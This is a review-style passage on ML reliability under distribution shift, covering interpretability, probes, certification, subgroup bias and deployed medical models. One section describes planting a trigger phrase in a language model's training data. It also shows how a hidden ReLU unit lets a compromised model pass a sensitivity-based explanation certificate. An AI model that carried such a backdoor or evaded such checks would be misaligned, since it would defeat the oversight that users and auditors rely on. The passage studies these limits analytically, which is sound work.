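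Rudin also argued that readable models are not generally less accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

Caruana and colleagues had found something similar in 2015 with records of pneumonia patients. Their readable model added up a separate curve for each factor, plus some for pairs of factors, and predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. In the model, asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of dying. Asthma patients had gone straight to intensive care, where the extra care lowered their risk. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have removed the care that produced the pattern. Doctors could see the pattern in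 the model's asthma term and correct the term.

Readable models can also be easier to certify. Gokavarapu and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for models whose structure the data determine uniquely. The simplest case is an additive model,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_m(x_m)

If each input has its own range, the highest score is the sum of the highest values of the separate terms, so a verifier can check each term on its own, without the case-splitting that neural networks require. For example, if a faulty sensor changes only x₃, and f₃ varies by at most 0.4, the fault cannot change any answer whose score is more than 0.4 from the decision threshold.

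Image models are harder to interpret because a single pixel means little. Older systems avoided the problem by using hand-written rules. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a mammography system from 1998 that looked for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines radiating from a common point. A modern alternative, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts features that a doctor would recognise, such as an asymmetrical mole, and then combines them with a simple formula. In its original tests in 2020, the method matched an ordinary network at grading arthritis in knee X-rays and did slightly worse at identifying birds. DeGrave had not seen a concept bottleneck model in clinical use.

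Interpretable models therefore seem to lose little accuracy on tables of meaningful measurements, though this is less certain for images. A readable model can still be brittle, because a rule about asthma is just as wrong after a change in treatment whether or not anyone can read it.

Others reply that accuracy matters more than understanding. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope for individual medical decisions, and that thorough validation, including at outside hospitals, is a better safeguard.

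### The COVID-19 detectors

Evidence from networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays gives both sides some support. In 2020, many research groups reported high accuracy for these networks. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical detector to find out what it had learned.

In the training data, the 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 with it came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly, and a model could use it as a shortcut. The detectors lost half of their predictive performance when the team tested them on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

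The drop alone did not identify the cause. Simpler models had the same problem, and it remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. They then produced saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm.

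DeGrave and colleagues checked these leads by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the first patient's odds as much, and only four raised the second's by more. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold.

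They also trained generative networks to make healthy X-rays look infected and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of variants and found that the choice of data mattered a great deal and the choice of architecture little.

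A test at another hospital would have exposed the drop in performance without interpretability methods, but some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, using sex as a cue could raise a detector's score in the outside test, and the detector could then fail at a third hospital where the proportions differed. The team attributes only a minority of the detectors' performance to real signs of the disease, and warns that outside testing alone may miss such shortcuts.

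The case is good evidence that explanations can help find a shortcut and choose a test for it, since researchers used the maps to form hypotheses and confirmed them with the edited images. It is weaker evidence that explanations are necessary, because researchers have found other medical shortcuts by comparing groups of patients or photographs. DeGrave's thesis describes detectors of collapsed lungs that relied on the chest drains doctors insert after diagnosis, and an approved skin-cancer detector that responded to surgical ink. Researchers tested the effect of the ink by comparing the detector's outputs before and after marking the skin.

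Some shortcuts can also be found in the data before anyone trains a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 paper on COVID-19 X-ray collections, uses classifiers that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate infected from healthy patients, that property is a potential shortcut. The method found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the open collection COVIDx, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. It cannot rule out shortcuts for which nobody has built a classifier.

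### Looking for an unknown shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues knew that something was wrong before they looked at a saliency map. Explanations are much less reliable without such a warning, and a developer whose model has passed every test doesn't have one.

Even a convincing saliency map may reveal little about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change completely. Plain gradient maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel changes the output, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the upper layers were random, because they mostly traced edges in the image.

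In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal planted shortcuts. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and in each set gave one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. Networks that relied on none of the signals served as a comparison.

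On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical images. But for networks that did not use the tag, the similarity was still between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer could easily raise a false alarm. Guided backpropagation scored highest in both cases, which fits the 2018 result. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign of the shortcut, and every method performed poorly on the blur.

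The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation | Not told of possible shortcuts | Told of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
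| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The only people who clearly rejected the classifier were those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores. These scores measure how strongly a concept, such as stripes, affects the output, so somebody has to name the concept first. But a developer who already suspects a hospital tag can run a simpler test by pasting the tag onto other images and counting the changed answers. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which networks relied on which signal.

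*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for different kinds of explanation and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. Better methods may therefore be possible, but an explanation that shows no shortcut is still poor evidence that the model has none.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Saliency maps relate the output to the input. Other methods examine the numbers a network calculates in between. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a vector h of these numbers:

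probability = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b come from labelled examples. A probe might estimate whether a language model's answer is correct, and so act as a cheap run-time monitor.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find the network's features without a predefined list of them. It converts h into a much longer vector z, with up to a million entries called latents, and then reconstructs h from z. It is trained to reconstruct h accurately with only a few latents active at once. Ideally, each latent then corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

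If latents captured real concepts, probes built on them should survive a change of wording or language better than ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on the language model Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). For each task, they fitted a probe to the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. On eight tasks with covariate shift, ordinary probes generalised better overall. Across 113 tasks without a shift, offering latent-based probes as an extra option slightly lowered average performance.

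A probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used a latent that an automatic description had linked to mentions of living rooms. The probe's AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. A check of the phrase in 15 other languages showed that the latent was most active in English and completely inactive in French. The description was reasonable for the English text it was based on, but it did not mention this limit. Dropping latents that looked irrelevant recovered only a little of the lost performance, so the main problem lay in the relevant latents.

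Latents did expose a real shortcut in another dataset, used to classify texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and checking where it was most active.

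Later work found the same fragility in probes that predict errors. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 of them. Their score is 1 if a probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. These are results for short answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Data used to train the probe | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Model's own probability |
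|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The last column uses the probability that the model gave to its own answer, a measure that needs no training. The middle-layer probe beat this measure only on familiar data. Some design choices that made little difference on familiar data had a large effect after a shift. Similarly, networks that score equally on an ordinary test can perform differently at a new hospital.

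Probes trained afresh on each dataset worked well, so the network still contained the information, but the relation between its activations and correctness had changed. This is concept shift for the original probe, so repairing that probe takes new labels.

Some probes still work under distribution shift. The probe in *Legible Failures* (2026) detects when a language model has confused which obligation belongs to which person or thing in a text. With new vocabulary, new filler text or more distractions, a fixed probe still outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested, by 0.10 on average. When two of these shifts occurred together, it outperformed confidence on five of the six. Training on varied data also helps. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that broad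 generalisation needed both a better design and more diverse examples.

### Certifying explanations

If explanations are this fragile, they may need their own certificates. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) argues that guarantees on predictions cannot substitute for guarantees on explanations.

Their proof uses an extra input v that is always 0 in the test distribution P, such as a sensor that responds only in an emergency. Take a reliable model with score s(x) and a compromised one with score

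s(x) + W · v

The two models give identical answers on P, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. After a shift that sets v to 1, the extra term can flip the second model's answers. In a constructed example, the reliable model was right 82% of the time after the shift and the compromised one 41%. The explanation certificate measures how sensitive the score is to each input and compares the result with a trusted reference. It detects the weight W immediately.

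The researchers also planted a trigger phrase in a language model's training data. Conformal coverage on clean text stayed between 88% and 90%, while the trigger's success rate rose from 39% without planting to 99% with it.

The theorem is correct and generalises the earlier example of stars and moons, but it shows less about explanations than the title suggests. It covers only evidence from samples of P, but a tester can usually choose other inputs. Setting v to 1 reveals the difference without access to the model's internals. However, it is hard to know that v is the input to change, and a trigger phrase could be one of countless combinations of words.

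A small change to the construction also defeats the explanation certificate. Let the compromised model's score be

s(x) + W · ReLU(v − ½)

When v is 0, the added unit is off, and a slight change to v leaves it off. The two models now have the same predictions and the same sensitivities everywhere on P. When v is 1, the score still changes by W/2. A certificate based on sensitivities at sampled inputs would pass both models.

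Shakhovska and colleagues also found the reverse problem in 30,066 Telegram messages from early 2026. As the news changed between January and May, conformal coverage fell from 93% to 82%, but the explanations stayed almost the same. They propose requiring both certificates, which catches more failures than either one alone. However, excluding a hidden unit like the one above requires analysing the weights over the whole range of possible inputs.

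### Shorter proofs from understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether understanding how a very small network works makes it easier to prove how accurate it is.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These networks are a simple form of the design behind language models. The four numbers can form about 16.8 million sequences, few enough to check every one. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

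The team worked out the network's method by studying its parameters. The network gives each number a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number 5 larger than another gets nearly 500 times the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof can use these facts to avoid checking every sequence. For example, Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. Wherever the interpretation leaves something unexplained, the proof has to assume the worst possible value. These are some of their 102 proof strategies, with average results:

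| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into three parts | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder bounds on sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening it by another factor of 16 loses 25 more points.

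The gap between the last two rows comes from how the proof adds up worst cases. Suppose the score is f(a, b) + g(b, c). A crude proof finds the lowest value of each part separately, which may pair two different values of b that can never occur together. If g depends mostly on b, the proof can move the average of g over c into the first part:

lowest score ≥ min[f(a, b) + average of g over c] + min[g(b, c) − average of g over c]

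The second term is now small, so little is lost. This helps only if someone knows that g barely depends on c. Across the 151 networks, bounds also tended to be tighter where the interpretation was more faithful, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations.

The main obstacle to scaling is that small approximation errors compound in the proof. The network's weighting rule comes from a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of that product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the proof had to assume that all the errors reinforced one another. This made the error bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy bound worthless. Deeper networks have many more steps at which this can happen. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case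 bounds with estimates for typical cases, but these would no longer be proofs.

A follow-up by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later in 2024 studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These are still toy problems, in which a formula gives every correct answer.

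Even a complete interpretation does not settle how often a model will err under distribution shift. The accuracies in the table assume that every sequence is equally likely. If no sequence becomes more than ten times as common in deployment, the error rate can rise at most tenfold. The exhaustive check then still guarantees an error rate below 1%, but the upper bound from the second proof rises from 4.7% to 47%, and the shorter proofs guarantee nothing.

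## Bias as a source of failure that averages hide

A model can get worse without changing at all, if the cases it handles badly become more common. Often those cases belong mostly to one group of people. The model is then biased, which here means that its error rate differs systematically between groups. Write p_g for a group's share of P and R_g for the model's error rate within that group. The overall risk is

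R_P = Σ p_g · R_g

and a test that reports only R_P hides the separate rates.

Suppose a model has 2% error on 95% of patients and 20% error on the other 5%, who are very old. Its average error is 2.9%. At a hospital where very old patients make up half the total, the average error is 11%, and at a clinic that treats only them, it is 20%. A change in the mix of patients is a distribution shift, and it can raise a site's average error as high as the model's error on its worst group.

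If only the groups' shares change, the overall error rate cannot exceed the largest group rate, 20%, whatever the mix. The argument is the same as for pure label shift. To certify this bound, the developer needs a complete list of groups and a trustworthy error rate for each, and both are hard to obtain.

### Small groups in large tests

A random test of 10,000 patients includes about 100 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Even if the model gets all 100 right, its error rate in that group could still be nearly 3%, according to the formula for failure-free testing. Even a 20% error rate in the group would be hard to notice in the average error rate, because it would add only 0.2 percentage points.

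The problem grows when categories are combined. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic categories make 60 groups. To have 95% confidence in all 60 bounds at once, the developer needs more than 95% confidence in each, so 100 cases without a failure put the upper bound on a group's failure rate at about 7% instead of 3%. Many of the 60 groups would have far fewer than 100 members. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used over 700,000 X-rays and still left out some subgroups because they had 15 members or fewer. One of its test sets contained only 37 X-rays marked "no finding" from patients over 80.

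Recruiting directly from the 1% group reduces the number of patients needed to bound its failure rate. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases from the group without a failure, and a random sample would have to include 300,000 patients to supply them.

### Where the differences come from

Some groups are scarce in the training data as well as the test data. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which reducing a group's share of the training X-rays often lowered performance for that group. Collecting more data from the group is the obvious remedy and sometimes works.

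Measuring error separately for each group does not reveal bias if the labels are wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) described a system for allocating extra care. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use it in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* to illustrate the danger of proxies. Such systems can use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Patients with less access to care cost less at the same level of illness, so the system underestimates their needs. If an audit also treated cost as the correct answer, a model that predicted cost perfectly would have zero error in every group, even though it would direct extra care to the wrong people.

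An instrument can also be less accurate for some people. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients from ethnic minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic, delaying their treatment. Suppose that among patients with a certain reading, 5% of one group and 20% of another truly have low oxygen. A patient with that reading has a 5.75% chance of low oxygen if the second group supplies 5% of those readings, and a 12.5% chance if it supplies half. A change in the mix of patients is therefore a concept shift for a model that has no information about group membership.

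Finally, a model can use group membership as a shortcut. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find disease in X-rays, then tested how well a simple classifier could read a patient's age, sex or race from the networks' internal features. Networks from which age could be read more accurately also had larger gaps in error between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 in recognising X-rays without disease, though this does not prove that the networks used age to decide.

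### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, which held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model marked as "no finding". In a system that decides who sees a doctor first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

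Only the collection from a Boston hospital recorded ethnicity and insurance. In it, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

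A model that was less accurate for a group would tend to make more errors of both kinds. Here the groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms, so the errors leaned toward labelling these patients healthy. The pattern did not hold in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed illness, but that collection comes from a research hospital that selects its patients, and it is also the one with the 37 X-rays.

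Which group a model appears to serve worst depends on how its errors are measured. For example, a model might screen 1,000 young patients, 100 of them ill, and clear 30 of the ill and 800 of the healthy. It might also screen 1,000 old patients, 700 of them ill, and clear 105 of the ill and 150 of the healthy. The model misses 30% of the ill young patients and 15% of the ill old ones, but only 3.6% of the cleared young patients are ill, compared with 41% of the cleared old ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in their data. When disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can equalise the rate of missed illness, the rate of false alarms and the share of cleared patients who are ill at the same time.

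The labels are also uncertain, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. Zhang and colleagues asked a radiologist to read 1,200 reports that such software had marked "no finding", and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40. The networks also performed worst on the oldest patients, so bad labels may explain part of the performance gap between age groups.

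To check the model without relying on the original labels, the team compared its predictions with facts from hospital records, such as whether a patient went home within ten days. The model's stated probabilities were about equally reliable for every group when judged by the original labels, but their reliability differed between age groups when judged by length of stay. Older patients may stay longer for other reasons, so this difference does not establish which labels were wrong, but it shows how a model can pass an audit because the audit's labels have the same flaw as the training data.

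The gaps persist in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 audit, examined models that learn from medical images together with text. On the Boston X-rays, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 X-rays, so the difference cannot be due to chance.

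### Pedestrians a detector misses

Studies of pedestrian detection put a number on the same problem in driving. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight published detectors on street photographs in which annotators had marked people's apparent age and sex. Skin-tone labels came with one of the four datasets. A detector misses a person if none of the boxes it draws overlaps that person well enough. In the revised version of the study, these are the average miss rates, in percent:

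| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

Every detector missed a much larger share of children than of adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label were children, so Cascade R-CNN's average miss rate was under 6%. Outside a school, where half the pedestrians might be children, the average would be about 16%.

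Part of the reason is that a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. These are also research detectors tested on single photographs. A car's cameras capture many frames a second, and the car may carry other sensors, so a miss rate of 26.6% is not the chance that a car will hit a child.

The first version of the study reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. The revised version, which used the same eight detectors and the same number of skin-tone labels, reported that they missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often on average, a difference that is not statistically significant. Only 789 of the labelled people had dark skin. The age gap is far better supported, because it was significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

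Bias can also follow non-demographic categories, such as posture. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, sorted 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities by posture. The eight detectors they tested tended to miss people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight, or whom the camera saw from the side. Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head. People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car, so this group matters a great deal for safety, but an audit by age, sex and skin tone would not have included it. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate, again Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest gaps between groups, so accuracy and fairness do not always conflict.

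A vehicle could detect all pedestrians equally well and still be biased in deciding when to yield to them. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) describes a benchmark for vehicles in which a language model makes driving decisions. It tests whether the model's decision to yield depends on a pedestrian's race or gender, as human drivers' decisions are known to do.

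### Fairness at the next hospital

A developer who finds a gap between groups can try to remove it before deployment, but the correction may not hold in the new setting. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a network to name skin conditions from photographs sent to a dermatology service in two American states. They counted an answer as correct if the true condition was among the network's top three. On new American cases, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, which most auditors would accept, but on 1,843 cases from Colombia the difference was 12.86 points.

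One condition under which gaps do carry over is

Q(x | y, g) = P(x | y, g)

for every group g and class y. This is the label-shift assumption applied within each group, so each group's error rate for a given disease stays fixed, and so do the gaps between groups. The team tested whether anything of this kind held. They compared the two sites' distributions of age and sex, then the frequency of each condition among patients of similar age and sex, then the images among patients who also shared a condition. All three had changed. Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed significantly in frequency, and the images differed too. Older women with one common type of growth, for example, typically had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

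A second experiment found that correcting a model's bias in one setting can increase it in another. The model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, both in the general units where it was trained and in the cardiac units where the team tested it. Adjusting its outputs cut the gap to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. Patients aged 45 to 64 had been among the worst served in the general units but among the best served in the cardiac units, so a correction in their favour could narrow the gap only in the general units.

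Yang and colleagues studied 3,456 networks trained on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients. They tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that ranked patients better in Boston also did so elsewhere, similar to the straight-line relation in the benchmark studies. But in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, networks with smaller fairness gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak.

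The reason is that a gap is a difference between two error rates, and a shift can move each by a different amount:

gap on Q = gap on P + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

One network trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for men and women there. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Since the gap at Stanford was already close to zero, closing it could not have prevented the one in Boston.

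The team did find a better way to choose a model without data from the new site. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and grouping, networks whose features encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap at the original site. This is a sensible rule for choosing between candidates, but the average result does not bound the gap in a new setting. The rule also needs care where sex or age is a real cause of a disease, as sex is for breast cancer, because removing that information can remove legitimate diagnostic information.

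### A certificate built from groups

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts the Hellinger certificate to groups. It divides the data into cells, one for each combination of group s and label y. The developer measures each cell's share of the data, p_sy, and the model's error in that cell, E_sy. In the simpler version, the shares may change but the distribution within each cell stays fixed.

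The certificate covers only what the paper calls fair distributions, in which every label is equally common in every group. A cell's new share is then the product of a group share k_s and a label share r_y, and the bound is the largest value of

Σ k_s · r_y · E_sy

that the Hellinger distance ρ allows, which means that

Σ √(p_sy · k_s · r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²

The k's must add up to 1, and so must the r's. Kang and colleagues prove that a computer can solve this problem efficiently and that some permitted distribution reaches the bound.

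The group certificate gives a much tighter bound than the general certificate. The earlier model had 2% error on most patients and 20% on the other 5%, for an average of 2.9%. Assume that disease is equally common in both groups and that error does not depend on it. Raising the small group's share to half is then a shift of ρ = 0.39. For a model with 2.9% average error, the general certificate bounds the error after this shift at about 45%, because it must also cover shifts towards the cases the model gets wrong. The group certificate gives the true figure of 11%.

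That precision depends on the assumptions. Heart disease is more common in old people than in young people at any real hospital, so real hospitals mostly fall outside the set of fair distributions. If the training data are far from fair in this sense, no permitted distribution lies within a small ρ, and there is no certificate. The fairness requirement makes more sense as a test of what a model has learned from unequal data than as a forecast of the conditions it will meet.

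A second version lets the contents of the cells change too. It requires a limit on the shift within each cell and a loss with a known maximum, and its bound is looser. Kang and colleagues tried both versions on six tables of data about people, including income, reoffending and law-school records, using networks with two layers of 20 units. For each setting they generated 30,000 shifted distributions. The certificate held, and in the first version the bound was close to the worst losses they found. The method needs only error statistics for each cell, so it could also be applied to a large image network, provided that every cell has enough cases, which was the problem with the 37 X-rays.

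The certified number is still an average over Q, so a group that stays small in every permitted distribution can have a very high error rate without raising it much. Kang and colleagues show that the bound tightens if the groups must be of similar size, but this works by excluding clinics that treat mainly one group, where the model may do the most harm.

### Equal error or a better worst case

Researchers disagree about what a developer should do with a gap. Equalised odds, a common standard, requires the rates of missed illness and false alarms to be the same in every group. Minimax fairness asks instead for the model whose worst group does best:

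choose f to minimise max_g R_g(f)

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue for equal rates of underdiagnosis across age, sex and ethnicity, even where disease is less common in one group. A low rate of disease in a group does not help a member who is ill. They also acknowledge that setting a separate threshold for each group requires knowing which group each patient belongs to, that the number of thresholds multiplies as categories are combined, and that full equality can mean deliberately making the model perform worse for some patients.

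Mittelstadt and colleagues call this last effect levelling down. Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the threshold for the second group might raise its rate to 80%, but with more false alarms. If raising it further would cause too many false alarms, the only way to make the rates equal is to cut the first group's rate to 80%. The model then misses 100 more of every 1,000 cancers in the first group and finds no more in the second. Software that maximises accuracy subject to equality will tend to do this, because changing the least certain answers in both groups reduces accuracy the least. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of a popular fairness toolkit, it reached equality by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other.

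Experiments on X-rays have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues compared nine training methods and found that those aiming at equalised odds achieved it only by making the model worse for every group. Methods aimed at the worst group did no better than balancing the groups in the training data. Yang and colleagues later closed large gaps between groups with little loss in AUC, at least at the original hospital. But their fairer models had larger differences between groups in how far doctors could trust the stated probabilities, a drawback that AUC does not measure.

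For a safety claim under shift, the worst group's error is more useful than the gap between groups. It bounds the error for any mix of the listed groups, whereas a gap of zero is compatible with 2% error everywhere or 40% everywhere. Even the lowest achievable worst-group error may be too high, so Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must meet. The gap is still worth measuring because it can be a sign of a shortcut or a bad label. Zhang and colleagues warn that some gaps reflect harder cases, such as old patients with several diseases. A developer should have to show that this is the cause, because mislabelled X-rays of old patients would produce the same gap.

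When no available model meets the minimum for some group, a developer can sometimes exclude that group from the operational design domain. A hospital could send every X-ray from a patient over 80 straight to a radiologist, if it has enough radiologists. A carmaker cannot keep children away from its cars, so it would need a better detector, another sensor, or a lower speed wherever children are likely to be.

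## Records of deployed systems in medicine and driving

Some learned systems have been in use long enough for researchers to compare predictions from pre-deployment evidence with later results. If developers' figures usually matched those results, people could reasonably trust such figures more than the theory alone would justify.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic tested the model at three sites and reported an AUC with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

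In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis model on records from more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63, which MedCity News (2021) loosely described as 63% of patients classified correctly. Patient Safety Solutions gives the sensitivity as 33%, so the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis. It also raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients and caught few cases that doctors had missed.

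Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. This difference in definitions is a form of concept shift. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent skill may have come from the judgment of the doctors it was supposed to warn.

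Epic's confidence interval accounted for chance variation in its own sample, but not for the effect of using the model at other hospitals or defining the disease differently. The meta-analysis combined several outside tests and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two main changes: Epic adopted a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital could train the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems:

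| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time, the AUCs Epic had reported, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to those measured in the study. The new version did better than the old one at every site. All four health systems had tuned the model on local data, so the study can't show how it would perform without local tuning.

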